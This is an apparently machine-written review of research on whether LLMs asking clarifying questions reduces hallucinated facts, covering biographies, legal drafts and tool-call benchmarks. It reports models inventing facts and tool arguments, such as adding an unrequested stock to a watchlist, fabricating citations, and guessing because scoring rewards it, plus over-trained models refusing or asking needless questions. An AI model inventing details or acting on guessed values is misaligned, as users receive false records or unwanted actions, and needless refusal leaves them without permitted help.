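# Whether asking users clarifying questions before generating reduces hallucinated facts in large language models

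## Why a model invents facts and how questions might prevent it

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a passage word by word. Such models underlie chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, and they sometimes generate false or unsupported statements, which researchers call hallucinations. One proposed remedy is to have the model ask clarifying questions before it writes, either to get missing information or to find out what the user meant. This is intuitive and easy to try, but few experiments have counted false statements with and without such questions, so it is hard to say whether they reduce the number.

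Suppose a user asks a model for a professional biography of Joan Pettifer, senior hospital pharmacist. Such a biography usually gives a university, a year of qualification, an employer, a specialism, and perhaps an award and an email address. The request contains none of these. The model can omit each missing fact, leave a marked blank for the user to fill, ask the user for it, or invent something plausible, such as a degree from the University of Bath in 2004.

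Several experiments from 2026 suggest that models often invent facts unless something discourages it. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, gave two small models reference material that covered only some parts of a three-part question. With no instruction on how to use the material, Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unsupported claim on 71% of the uncovered parts and Llama 3.1 8B on 90%. Adding one sentence that told the models to answer only from the material and admit the gaps cut those rates to 0% and 6%. The pilot had only 30 cases, all written by one author, but the choice of cases is unlikely to explain such a large effect.

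The format of the requested answer also affects whether a model invents facts. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) showed thirteen models a social-media post with counts of likes and replies but no reply text, then asked how people had reacted. When OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered in prose, it invented a reaction in one of forty trials. When it had to fill in a form with a required field for sentiment, it invented one in all forty, and when the form allowed "insufficient evidence" it never did. Nine open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) invented reactions in 60 to 100% of trials even when they had that option, while Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to complete the required form at all. These rates do not transfer directly to biographies, because prose lets a model leave details out, but readers still expect a biography to include certain kinds of facts.

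Models seem to ask clarifying questions rarely. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models answering ambiguous questions seldom asked for clarification and almost never refused, although they could recognise the ambiguity. Claude models asked more often than the others. *ClarEval* (2026) found that programming assistants' most common failure in single-message use was to silently assume an answer and carry on.

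### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, traced invented facts to two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict text. It learns spelling almost perfectly because spelling follows patterns that recur constantly. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the model can't work out a person's birthday if the training text never gives it, but it has still learned that a sentence about a birthday should contain a date.

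Their proof compares generating statements with an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid. The test for that task consists half of valid statements and half of random errors, and the model's own probabilities serve as the judge. The result is a lower bound:

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's outputs that are errors, and err_iiv is the share of test statements that it misjudges ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, so |V|/|E| is small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones, as with a birthday, which has 364 wrong dates. δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in the training text, and pretraining pushes it towards zero. A model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones misjudges about half the test statements. The bound then approaches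 1, so nearly everything the model outputs about birthdays is an error.

A related bound applies to facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays do, a pretrained model should get at least roughly 20% of birthdays wrong. Joan Pettifer's university probably doesn't appear in that text at all, which makes an error even more likely.

The bound does not make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, and later training could teach a model to hold back where it lacks knowledge. Their second argument is that scoring discourages this. Most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and nothing for any other response. A guess with probability p of being right therefore earns p points on average, while admitting ignorance earns zero, so guessing scores better however small p is. Kalai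 and colleagues note that such grading also gives no credit for omitting doubtful details or asking for clarification. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the argument published in *Nature*, repeats the point. On a biography benchmark scored this way, a model would earn zero whether it left out Pettifer's university, marked a blank, asked for it or got it wrong.

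OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, declined to answer 1% of the questions, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. Its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. The older model ranks higher on accuracy even though it gave far more wrong answers.

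As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question itself. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t), which is above zero only when p is greater than t. When t is 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so a model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure.

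It is unsettled how much of the inventing comes from these incentives. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) traces some of the same pressure to training on human ratings, because raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones and the model learns that preference. In the most direct test, *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), Naboulsi put 900 questions to twelve saved versions of open models, some from before and some from after post-training (the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant). Fabricated citations rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. Asking for citations also sharply increased fabrication in the post-trained versions, but not in the three purely pretrained ones that Naboulsi first tested. However, the increase was not concentrated where it should have been if incentives were the cause, and plain instruction-following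 would produce much the same numbers. Instruction-following also fits the biography rather well, since the user asked for a biography and the model wrote what biographies contain.

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) raises a more radical objection, arguing that a model can only generate a continuation, so "guessing" is not a choice it makes over some alternative. The premise is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because "I don't know" and "Which university did she attend?" are also continuations. GPT-5.5's near-perfect record in Usman's prose condition is hard to reconcile with the claim that a model has no alternative to inventing facts.

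This theory explains why a model might fail to ask questions, but it doesn't show that asking them helps. In a small example of this failure, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, and each gave a different wrong answer. A reliable human assistant would have admitted ignorance or asked for context.

### What counts as a hallucination

Researchers define "hallucination" differently. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, examined 91 papers from five major conferences with the word in their titles. Of these, 40% used it to mean any factual error, 35% an error stated confidently, 21% a departure from a supplied source, and 4% an answer inconsistent with itself. Kim and colleagues favour defining it as an error stated confidently. They also surveyed 24 first authors of such papers. Twenty-three said that hallucination should be distinguished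 from uncertainty, but four said that their own work had done so.

Here, a hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by its input, its sources or what it learned in training. A fabricated detail is a specific hallucinated item, such as an invented award, date or email address.

The number of hallucinations depends on the definition. Suppose the model writes that Pettifer studied at Bath, and by luck she did. That is a hallucination under the definition used here, because the model had no grounds for the statement, but not under a definition based on factual error. Suppose the model also writes, correctly, that pharmacists in Britain register with the General Pharmaceutical Council. Under a definition based on faithfulness to a source, that is a hallucination because the request never mentioned it, but it isn't one here because the training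 text supports it. Mohammadi's figures of 71% and 90% rely on a source-based definition. They include every claim that went beyond the supplied material, even the true ones, so they probably overstate hallucination as defined here.

Results are hard to combine when studies define hallucination differently. Partly for this reason, *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a scoping review of 21 sources, did not pool its figures.

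### User-held facts and public facts

Pettifer's employer is a user-held fact, meaning one that the user knows and the model cannot look up. The name of her professional regulator is a public fact, meaning one recorded in sources open to anyone, like a court ruling or a city's population. A model that lacks a user-held fact requires different help from one that lacks a public fact. The same kind of detail can fall into either group. A university degree is a public fact for a famous person, but for most people it is user-held, and the model can get it right only if somebody who knows it supplies it.

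Public facts can come from model memory, meaning what a model can state from training alone. This memory has gaps. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* describes training data as containing errors and outdated information up to a fixed knowledge cutoff, the date after which the data contains little or nothing. If the regulator changed its registration rules after that date, a model working from memory may confidently state the old rules. A clarifying question helps only if the user knows what changed, which they may not, so a web search is the more obvious remedy.

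Rewording a request does little when the model lacks the fact it needs. Kim and colleagues asked two mid-sized open models trivia questions in many paraphrases and under several settings. They attributed the errors that no variation corrected to absent or inaccessible knowledge. Methods that brought in outside information repaired about 20% of those errors, and the other methods repaired almost none. This supports the premise behind clarifying questions, that missing knowledge has to come from outside the model, but it also suggests that outside information often fails to supply the particular fact needed. Asking a user directly about her own career should work better, since her answer is the missing fact.

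### Three procedures

A bare prompt states the task but leaves out facts it needs, as the request for Pettifer's biography does. A full prompt is a single message that contains every fact the task needs, here including her university and employer.

Asking first means the model questions the user and writes only after getting answers. Help Me Think proposes this as a prompting method for people who do not know what to put in a prompt, and claims that it reduces invented facts.

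In multi-turn correction, the model writes a draft from the prompt alone, and the user then says what to fix in follow-up messages. Pettifer would immediately notice a false claim that she studied at Bath, but she might miss an outdated sentence about registration rules.

### A rough count of false statements

Kalai and colleagues treat a biography with one falsehood and a biography with six as equally erroneous, and remark that counting the errors would be more natural. The formula below does so. It is this text's own illustration and comes from no study:

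expected false claims = m·g + s·d + w·h

In the first term, m is the number of user-held details that the text states or needs but the user hasn't supplied, and g is the chance that the model invents each one. In the second, s is the number of facts the user has supplied, and d is the chance that the model distorts each one, as models sometimes do. In the third, w is the number of claims drawn from the model's memory, and h is their error rate. *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* similarly distinguishes hallucinations induced by deficient prompts from those internal to the model, which correspond loosely to the first and third terms.

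Six facts about Pettifer are missing (her university, year, employer, specialism, award and email address), so m is 6. The short request supplies four facts (her name, profession, seniority and hospital setting), so s is 4. In this example, the text also makes two general claims about pharmacy from memory. The probabilities g = 0.5, d = 0.05 and h = 0.2 are invented. If the user then supplies five of the six missing facts by answering questions, m falls to 1 and s rises to 9.

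| Case | m·g | s·d | w·h | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biography from a bare prompt | 6 × 0.5 = 3.0 | 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 | 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 | 3.6 |
| Biography after five answers | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 9 × 0.05 = 0.45 | 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 | 1.35 |

Each answer moves one fact from the first term to the second and lowers the expected number of false claims by g − d, here 0.45. Five answers lower it by 2.25. The sum holds even if errors tend to occur together, because expected values still add. It assumes that the user's answers are true and that g, d and h stay the same as the conversation gets longer, and the second assumption may well be wrong.

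How much asking reduces false claims depends heavily on g. Suppose one sentence in the prompt forbids invention and works as well as it did for Claude Haiku 4.5 in Mohammadi's test, so that g is zero. The bare prompt then yields 0.6 expected false claims, and adding the user's five answers raises that to 0.85 because there are more supplied facts to distort. Asking would still produce a much better biography, with an employer and a university, but it would no longer reduce hallucination. An experiment that compares asking first only with a bare prompt that lacks this instruction will therefore overstate the benefit of the questions.

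Clarifying questions do not reduce false claims in a history essay under any of these settings, unless the user can fill a gap in the model's memory. An essay on the causes of the Thirty Years' War needs no facts from the user, so m is 0. Twenty claims from memory at h = 0.2 give four expected false claims, and questions about length or emphasis do not change h. If the user supplies a fact the model lacks, such as a finding published after the knowledge cutoff, one claim moves from the third term to the second and the expected number of false claims falls by h − d, or 0.15.

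The formula gives the same result whether the user supplies facts in answer to questions or in a single message. If Pettifer had typed the same nine facts at the start, the total would also have been 1.35. With all six missing facts supplied, by either route, it would be 0.9. Asking first can therefore improve on a single prompt only by drawing out facts that the user would not have volunteered. Such facts do seem to be common. *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025) built its test from professional writing tasks by hiding details that a good text needs and that users rarely state outright, so the model could get them only by asking. Pettifer, for example, may not have mentioned where she trained because she didn't realise the model lacked that information.

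## Help Me Think: writing from a user's answers

*HELP ME THINK* (Mishra and Nouri, 2022) makes the most direct claim that asking first prevents hallucination. Mishra and Nouri wanted to help people with no skill at prompting get customised writing from GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model. Existing methods of steering such a model required users to write examples, explanations or detailed instructions, which Mishra and Nouri thought limited the use of these methods. They instead had the model ask the user questions.

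"Help Me Think" appeared in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT, and was revised in June 2023. GPT-3 is now many generations old, so the paper's numbers are a poor guide to how often a current model would go wrong. The sample outputs are more useful today because they show where a model can invent things even after the user has answered its questions.

### The three stages

In the first stage, the model generates questions. A short first-person prompt presents it as an expert who will ask questions before doing the task. Only the name of the task changes between uses. For Joan Pettifer, the prompt would open with something like "I am an expert biographer. I will ask some questions to collect information and then write the biography." A model that continues text is likely to follow this with a question.

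In the second stage, the user answers the questions. In the third, the model receives the questions and answers and is instructed to write the piece from them.

The model was trained on many biographies, so it can generate questions about what they usually cover. These questions can draw out facts that Pettifer would not have volunteered.

The weakness of this design is that the model asks all its questions before it sees any answers, so it has no stage for following up on a vague answer or noticing that two answers conflict.

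### What the experiment measured

Mishra and Nouri tested the method with text-davinci-002, a 2022 version of GPT-3, on six kinds of writing: biographies, travel plans, dialogues, poems, event summaries and stories. The model produced 68 questions, about eleven per task. They collected 2,040 question-and-answer pairs, which is 68 times 30, so each task seems to have had a fixed list of questions that was answered thirty times. The model used these answers to write 180 texts, thirty for each task, and three annotators judged each text.

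The table gives the main results. The counts follow from the published percentages.

| What the annotators looked for | Texts that passed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No unrelated information | 169 of 180 | 93.89% |
| Supplied facts absorbed, lenient rule | 126 of 180 | 70% |
| Supplied facts absorbed, strict rule | 74 of 180 | 41.11% |
| Travel plans only, lenient rule | 1 of 30 | 3.33% |
| Travel plans only, strict rule | 0 of 30 | 0% |

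The first figure measures relevance, although it looks closest to a hallucination rate. A biography containing an invented award could pass, because an award is relevant to a biography. A text could also fail because it included a true statement unrelated to the task.

The absorption figures measure whether the user's facts reached the finished text, not whether the model invented others. Absorption matters because asking questions first does no good if the model ignores the answers. But a biography could pass on absorption by using all of Pettifer's answers, even if it also added a fictitious prize. Leaving out half of her answers would make it fail, even if every sentence were true.

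Travel plans account for much of the poor result on absorbing the user's facts. Of the other 150 texts, 125 (83%) passed the lenient rule, but only 74 (49%) passed the strict one.

Mishra and Nouri also scored the texts for coherence, which came to 99.36%. This measure gives credit for context that the model adds around the user's answers. That context can be harmless, like a sensible transition between two facts, but it can also be a sentence about a distinguished career, which may be false. A text can therefore score high on coherence and still contain a good deal of hallucination, and the measure might even reward it.

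The choice of tasks limits what the experiment could show about hallucinated facts. Writers are supposed to invent things in stories, poems and dialogues. Only the biographies, travel plans and event summaries, which account for half of the 180 texts, consist mainly of statements that a reader would take as fact.

### The claim that questions fix hallucination

Mishra and Nouri wrote that chatbots hallucinate when they produce customised content and that their method "fixes this issue". They made a similar claim about the knowledge cutoff, reasoning that users can supply facts newer than the model's training data. They also said that users who answer questions first have fewer corrections to make afterwards.

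All three claims rest on a qualitative comparison with ChatGPT and Google's Bard. Neither chatbot existed when the paper's first version appeared, so the comparison must have been added in the revision. The abstract of the version published at a computational linguistics conference (Mishra and Nouri, 2023) names ChatGPT alongside GPT-3, but all 180 scored texts came from GPT-3.

The experiment did not count hallucinations. It also did not measure the same writing tasks without the model asking questions, so even a perfect score could not show that the questions were responsible. The chatbot conversation in the appendix produces a poem. Readers do not normally take a poem's details as statements of fact, so a poem can show that a text has become more personal but is a poor test of whether it has become more truthful.

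The argument about the knowledge cutoff has another gap, because the model chooses its questions based on outdated training. Even if Pettifer knew about a recent change to the registration rules, the model would have no particular reason to ask her about it. The method should work better when the user's request is about the recent event, because the model then has an obvious reason to ask what happened.

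A text written from eleven answers plausibly needs less correction than one written from a single sentence, but answering eleven questions also takes effort. A fair comparison would count the user's effort in both answering and correcting.

### Two sample outputs

The paper's sample biography of a man called John adds three things that were not in his answers. It credits him with a "prestigious university", mentions "numerous awards", and praises his character.

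The clearest example of a fabricated detail is the claim that John had won numerous awards. The claim is factual, the model had no grounds for it, and it could embarrass him if an employer asked about it. Either the model had not asked about awards, in which case its question list was incomplete, or it had asked and John had named none. The second possibility would be worse for the method, because the model would have invented something on a point that the user had just addressed.

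The university is a slightly less clear case, since "prestigious" is partly a judgement, but the biography still tells readers something about John's education that he never said. The praise of his character is harder to classify. It probably shouldn't count as a hallucination, because biographies often contain flattery and few readers would treat it as fact, but it still gives readers a description of John that didn't come from anyone who knows him.

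These additions, such as "numerous awards" with no award or year named, are vaguer than the ones a model tends to produce from a bare prompt, such as a false claim of a degree from the University of Bath in 2004. That may be a benefit of the user's answers, which had already supplied the main facts of the biography. One sample cannot establish how often the method produces false claims, but authors usually print examples that show their method at its best, and this one contains at least one plain invention.

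The sample travel plan has a different fault. The user says there are six people in the party but gives seven ages. A human travel agent would have asked about this before booking, but nothing in the procedure prompts that question, and a plan for either number contradicts one of the user's answers. The rough count of false statements given earlier assumed that the user's answers are true, and an ordinary mistake like this one breaks that assumption.

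The list of questions also leaves out where the party wants to go. This is surprising for a model presented as an expert, since the destination is about the most important fact a user can supply for a travel plan. A fixed list repeats its omissions in every plan, so if the thirty scored travel plans used the same questions, all thirty had this gap.

The central facts in Mishra and Nouri's sample texts did come from the user, which was the method's main purpose. John's answers replaced details that the model would otherwise have had to invent or leave out, and that is a large improvement. Mishra and Nouri also called for further experiments. But "fixes" is too strong a word, because the sample biography shows that the method only reduced the problem.

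### Later tests of similar methods

Later researchers have built similar systems with newer models rather than repeating the original experiment. In the closest parallel, *In With the Old*, Lauritsen and Westermann (2026) wanted to help people without lawyers write legal texts. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on three kinds of document: a complaint about a rented apartment, a contract for the sale of goods, and an employment agreement based on a template. For each, they wrote five flawed drafts, most of them missing required information. GPT-4o read the requirements and the draft and asked for what was missing. The researchers wrote the answers, and GPT-4o then produced a corrected document.

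The questions covered all the missing elements in 14 of the 15 cases. The researchers found no hallucinations in any of the 15 finished documents, even though the writing prompt did not forbid the model to add facts. This result is much better than John's biography would suggest, and it comes from one of the few checks for invented facts in texts written from a user's answers.

The count treated only entirely new facts as hallucinations, a view Lauritsen and Westermann call "relatively generous." In one draft, a water leak had ruined the writer's computer. The finished text added that the computer was essential to the writer's personal and professional activities, and that its loss had caused financial harm and significant inconvenience. Financial harm follows fairly naturally from a ruined computer, but professional use doesn't, since plenty of people never use their computer for work. Lauritsen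 and Westermann acknowledged that this could be seen as embellishment and recommended better prompts or human review. A tenant making a claim against a landlord could end up asserting something untrue about their own losses.

Their printed sale contract contains a less conspicuous example. The draft said that the writer was selling a car to Reed Thomas, who would pick it up on December 20, 2024. The requirements called for the date of sale. GPT-4o asked for the car, the price, the seller's name and whether the sale was "as-is", but not for the date of sale. The finished contract gives December 20 as the date of both the agreement and the sale. Lauritsen and Westermann noted that in one case the model had failed to separate the date of sale from the date of delivery, but they still counted all five contracts as free of hallucinations. By the definition used here, the date of sale is fabricated,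 because the user had given only a pickup date. The guess is reasonable and might be right, but a seller could easily sign the contract without noticing it.

Extra questions caused problems too. Lauritsen and Westermann had told GPT-4o to ask only about the listed requirements, but it often asked about other things. For the apartment complaint, these questions were mostly useful, such as whether the landlord had replied. For the employment agreement, it asked about parts of the template that were meant to stay fixed, such as the start date, and then used the answers to change them. Only one of the five employment agreements complied with its instructions. The new wording was wrong for the document, but it was not hallucinated, because it came from the user's answers.

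Fifteen documents are too few to establish a low rate of invention. If about 18% of all documents generated this way contained invented facts, a sample of fifteen would still have none one time in twenty. The experiment also had no condition without questions. Without the user's answers, GPT-4o might have left blanks in the contract, in which case the questions made it complete but no more truthful.

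A larger project in Canada also had to deal with incomplete answers. Community Legal Education Ontario, a legal information charity, runs online questionnaires that turn users' answers into court documents. Bornmann, Hills and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI*, describe a tool that rewrites those documents as more persuasive narratives. People rather than a model designed the main questionnaire, so it should be less likely to omit something as basic as a destination. The team ran more than three hundred tests on hypothetical cases. Some testers deliberately left questions blank or answered "I don't know", as real users do.

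The report's summary states that the project "effectively eliminated hallucinations" but gives no count. Elsewhere, Bornmann and colleagues report that the model sometimes omitted important facts or made them inaccurate by changing them, and that it could infer false facts or add inaccurate context when answers were sparse. An inaccurate inference presented as fact in an affidavit is a hallucination under the definition used here, so the summary must either use a narrower definition or describe the tool after later improvements. The team had repeatedly revised its prompts, partly to discourage unsupported inferences, and those revisions may have contributed as much to any improvement as the questionnaire did.

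The finding about sparse answers applies fairly well to John's biography. If Pettifer answers "I don't know" when asked for her year of qualification, or skips the question, the model still lacks that date. It would help if the model then left the detail out, but asking the question doesn't guarantee that it will.

The evidence is better for the original aim of making prompting easier. In *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions*, Miura, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a system in which GPT-4o reads an incoming email, asks the user multiple-choice questions about how to respond, and drafts the reply. Twelve Japanese participants each answered six emails with this system, six by writing their own prompts for the AI, and six with no AI. They worked faster and reported a lower workload with the questions than with either alternative. They also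 typed less than when they wrote their own prompts.

Eighteen other people rated the replies for politeness, readability and how well they met the sender's requests. Replies written from users' answers averaged 5.88 out of 7 for meeting the sender's requests, against 5.68 for ordinary prompting and 5.19 for no AI. Their overall quality was significantly higher than without AI, but not significantly higher than with ordinary prompting. Miura and colleagues did not check the emails for false statements, and a reply could score well on all three measures but still promise a meeting at a time when the user is busy.

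A prompt may not be enough to make a model ask. In *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026), Zeng, Das and colleagues gave the small open model Qwen3-8B writing requests that left out requirements. It produced a document in its first message every time until they trained it to do otherwise. *Follow-Up Questions Improve Documents Generated by Large Language Models* (2024) made the comparison that Mishra and Nouri lacked by collecting users' comments on documents written with and without questions.

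## Tool calls with missing details

Invented facts are much easier to count when a model fills in a form for another piece of software than when it writes a biography or a contract. The form lists the required facts, so a researcher can remove one from the user's request and see whether the model asks for it or makes it up. With a biography or a contract, somebody has to read the whole text, and readers can disagree about what counts as invented.

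### What a tool call is

A language model only generates text, so it can't change a calendar or buy a share on its own. Developers therefore give it tools, which are small programs that do such things on request. Each tool has a schema, which describes what the tool does and what information it takes. Programmers call each piece of information an argument, and the schema marks some arguments as required. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a short structured message with the tool's name and a value for each argument. Other software then runs the tool and returns the result to the model.

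Suppose Joan Pettifer tells an assistant to put a meeting with the ward pharmacists in her calendar for Thursday. The calendar tool requires a title, a date and a start time, but she hasn't given a start time. This is a missing argument, a value that the tool requires and the user has not given. The model can ask her for the time, or it can fill in one itself, such as 10:00. That time would be a fabricated detail, because the model would be passing it to the calendar as what Pettifer wanted.

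The assistant doesn't need to ask the user about some missing details. If Pettifer asks it to email a colleague, it may be able to find the address with a directory tool. Only Pettifer knows the start time, so the assistant has to ask her for it.

### A stock that the user never named

*Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a conversation in which a user asks to add a company's stock to a watchlist but doesn't say which company. One model assumed Apple, looked up its ticker symbol and added AAPL to the list. When the user then named the company, Zeta Corp, the model added ZETA but left AAPL on the list.

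The second call was correct but did not remove the first entry. Zhou and colleagues call the damage irreversible, which is a little strong, since a user who noticed the entry could presumably delete it. They also trained a model to handle such cases. It asked for the company's name and waited for the answer before making a call, so its watchlist contained only Zeta.

### Early evidence

Farn and Shin (2023) had reported the same fault three years earlier in *ToolTalk*, which tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 78 conversations involving 28 simulated tools for email, calendars, alarms and similar tasks. One common failure was the premature call, in which a user said something like "I want to create an event" and the model made up plausible details and created one. When an invented value caused an error, the models tended to invent another. Premature calls accounted for 18 of GPT-3.5's 67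 failing turns and 16 of GPT-4's 50. These counts don't show how often the models invented a value when one was missing, because they cover only failing turns.

Farn and Shin separated tools that change something from tools that only look something up. An invented value in a search usually does little harm, but wrongly deleting an alarm can make someone oversleep, and some actions are permanent.

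In *Learning to Ask*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a prompt could make models ask clarifying questions. They first had ten volunteers write 1,000 requests for 100 real tools, then sorted the faulty requests by type of fault. Of these, 56% lacked key information, even though the volunteers wrote each request for a specific tool. The rest contained errors or ambiguous references, or asked for something the tool couldn't do.

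To build the benchmark, Wang and colleagues took 200 valid requests from an existing collection and introduced these faults by hand. For each request, they wrote down the question a model should ask, the user's answer and the correct tool calls. A program played the user, giving the prepared answer if the model's question was close enough in meaning to the expected one and otherwise replying that it had no more information.

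The "Ask-when-Needed" prompt adds a step before each tool call. The model checks the request against the tool's description, asks the user about anything that is missing or seems wrong, and calls the tool only once it has the details it needs. The prompt also includes worked examples.

When requests lacked information, GPT-4o asked the expected question 52% of the time without this prompt and 90% with it. Its tool calls improved much less, from 48% correct to 58%, and its satisfactory final answers rose only from 34% to 36%. The gains were larger when GPT-4o used a planning method that searches through alternative sequences of calls, with correct calls rising from 20% to 60%. With the prompt, OpenAI's o3-mini went from never asking the expected question to asking it 78% of the time, and its correct calls rose from 16% to 54%.

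The prompt clearly made models ask questions, and asking usually led to better calls. But a call can be wrong for reasons unrelated to the missing value, such as the choice of tool, so these figures don't measure how often models invented values. GPT-4o completed only 54% of comparable requests that had nothing wrong with them, which limits how much asking could help. Correct calls may also include invented values, since o3-mini may have guessed well when it made the right call without asking for the missing information.

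### When2Call

*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) provides the most useful counts for missing arguments. For each of the benchmark's 3,652 requests, a model must choose whether to answer directly, call a tool, ask a follow-up question or say that it can't help. Every request needs live data, a database or some other tool, so the benchmark counts any direct answer as a hallucination. A follow-up question is the correct choice for 1,062 requests.

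Ross and colleagues built those 1,062 items from complete requests people had written for the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use. They picked one required argument and had another language model, Mixtral 8x22B, rewrite the request without it. A request for the weather in London on Friday might lose the day. Mixtral then wrote a question asking for the missing value. Ross and colleagues used only tools with at least two required arguments, because removing the sole argument would leave an empty request such as "What is the current stock price?" They checked 50 of the rewritten requests by hand and found no faults, although 3 of 50 follow-up questions asked the user to confirm something already stated.

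In the main test, Ross and colleagues gave each model four prewritten replies, one for each behaviour, rather than having it write its own. They recorded which reply the model rated most probable. The table shows the results for requests with a missing value and for the 1,295 complete requests, where calling the tool was correct. The percentages are calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Value missing: called anyway | Value missing: asked | Request complete: called | Request complete: asked needlessly |
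|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 95% | 4% | 99% | under 1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39% | 60% | 83% | 16% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 34% | 64% | 86% | 13% |
| xLAM 7B | 31% | 60% | 58% | 30% |
| Minitron 8B, ordinary tool training | 69% | 27% | 97% | 2% |
| Minitron 8B, trained on When2Call examples | 27% | 71% | 88% | 10% |
| Minitron 8B, preference training | 24% | 64% | 77% | 11% |

The first four models had no training on When2Call. Llama called the tool almost every time, whether or not it had the information. xLAM asked about as often as the Qwen models when a value was missing, but it also asked on 30% of complete requests, so its questions are a weaker sign that it had detected a missing value. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model did only slightly better than one a tenth as large.

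Ross and colleagues then trained their own Minitron models in two ways. The first used examples of the correct reply. The second, preference training, showed the model a correct and an incorrect reply to the same request and made the correct one more probable. Each method cut calls with a missing value from 69% to about 25%.

Ross and colleagues recommend preference training, which did best across the whole benchmark. The case for it is weaker when arguments are missing. The preference-trained model made slightly fewer unsupported calls in these cases than the model trained on examples, but it asked less often. In 10% of them, it said it couldn't help when one question would have been enough.

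The paper's headline "tool hallucination" rate measures how often a model chose a tool call when it had no tools. Preference training cut that rate from 19% to 1.2% in the 8B model, but when arguments were missing, the model still chose an unsupported call 24% of the time.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Tool Hallucination via Reliability Alignment*, used a similar training method. They gave models two extra actions, one for talking to the user and one for switching tools. Training ranked a correct call above both actions, and both actions above a call with invented content. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average share of hallucinated calls in a task fell from 50.8% to 14.6%. These figures combine complete requests, 262 tasks with missing values and tasks with unsuitable tools, so the effect on missing values alone could be larger or smaller. Xu and colleagues also classed the tasks with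 missing values as unsolvable, so a model succeeded on them by not making the call, and the test did not show whether a user's answer would have led to a correct one.

Xu and colleagues also found that increasing ordinary tool training from 1,000 to 5,000 examples raised task success but did not reduce hallucination. They suggest that such examples mostly show successful calls, so a model learns little from them about when not to make a call. The ordinary Minitron model in the table fits that explanation, since it handled complete requests very well but usually made the call even when a value was missing.

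### What the extra questions cost

A model that asks more often will also ask some needless questions. Whether that is worthwhile depends partly on how many requests are incomplete. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of every 1,000 requests lack a value. At the rates Ross and colleagues measured, training Minitron on When2Call examples would prevent about 43 unsupported calls and add about 78 needless questions. If half the requests lacked a value, it would prevent about 214 unsupported calls and add about 43 needless questions. Asking two needless questions seems worthwhile to avoid one mistaken share purchase, but probably not to avoid one mistaken weather search.

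After preference training, Minitron also chose the correct call less often on complete requests, falling from 97% to 77%. About half of that drop came from the model saying it couldn't help. These figures may overstate the damage. On the leaderboard's own test of complete requests, the 8B model's accuracy hardly changed, at 62.2% before training and 62.5% after, though a smaller 4B model's fell from 57.9% to 54.0%. The trained models also scored considerably better overall when they wrote their own replies, so the prewritten ones seem to have put them at a disadvantage.

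Wang and colleagues found that their prompt had little effect on complete requests. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 54% to 51%, while Claude 3.5 Haiku's rose from 60% to 64%. On requests with missing information, GPT-4o asked an average of 0.62 irrelevant or repeated questions with step-by-step reasoning. Gemini 1.5 Flash with the search method asked the most, averaging 5.34. The program counted any question unlike the expected one as irrelevant, so some of these questions may have been sensible.

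Training can also make a model too cautious. When Zhou and colleagues rewarded a small Qwen3 model only for choosing the right behaviour, its score on requests with insufficient information in ToolSandbox, another test of tool use, rose from 90.8 to 96.0, but its overall score fell from 52.9 to 39.4. Their own method, which also rewards the model for being more certain of right choices than wrong ones, scored 56.4 overall. On a different benchmark, the same method raised success in conversations with a missing value from 35% to 45.5% but lowered success in long conversations from 51% to 34.5%.

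In one of their examples, a user planning a drive wanted to know whether the car had enough fuel. The model needlessly asked for zip codes, although it had a tool that could find them from the city names. It later failed to add the 30 gallons the user requested, so the tank still held 10. It isn't certain that the question caused this failure.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration is the Bottleneck*, tested 26 models on longer conversations from the Berkeley leaderboard. In 200 of these, the user's request lacked a required value, so the model should have asked for it. In another 200, the necessary tool was unavailable, so the model should have said it couldn't do the task. A program classified each reply by its format and wording. The table gives the share of conversations in which the model took the right action at any point and, for those with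 a missing value, the share that the leaderboard's own grader passed.

| Model | Asked when a value was missing | Refused when a tool was absent | Passed when a value was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.5% | 40.0% | 41.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.0% | 65.5% | 41.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.0% | 66.5% | 39.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 91.0% | 26.0% | 45.5% |
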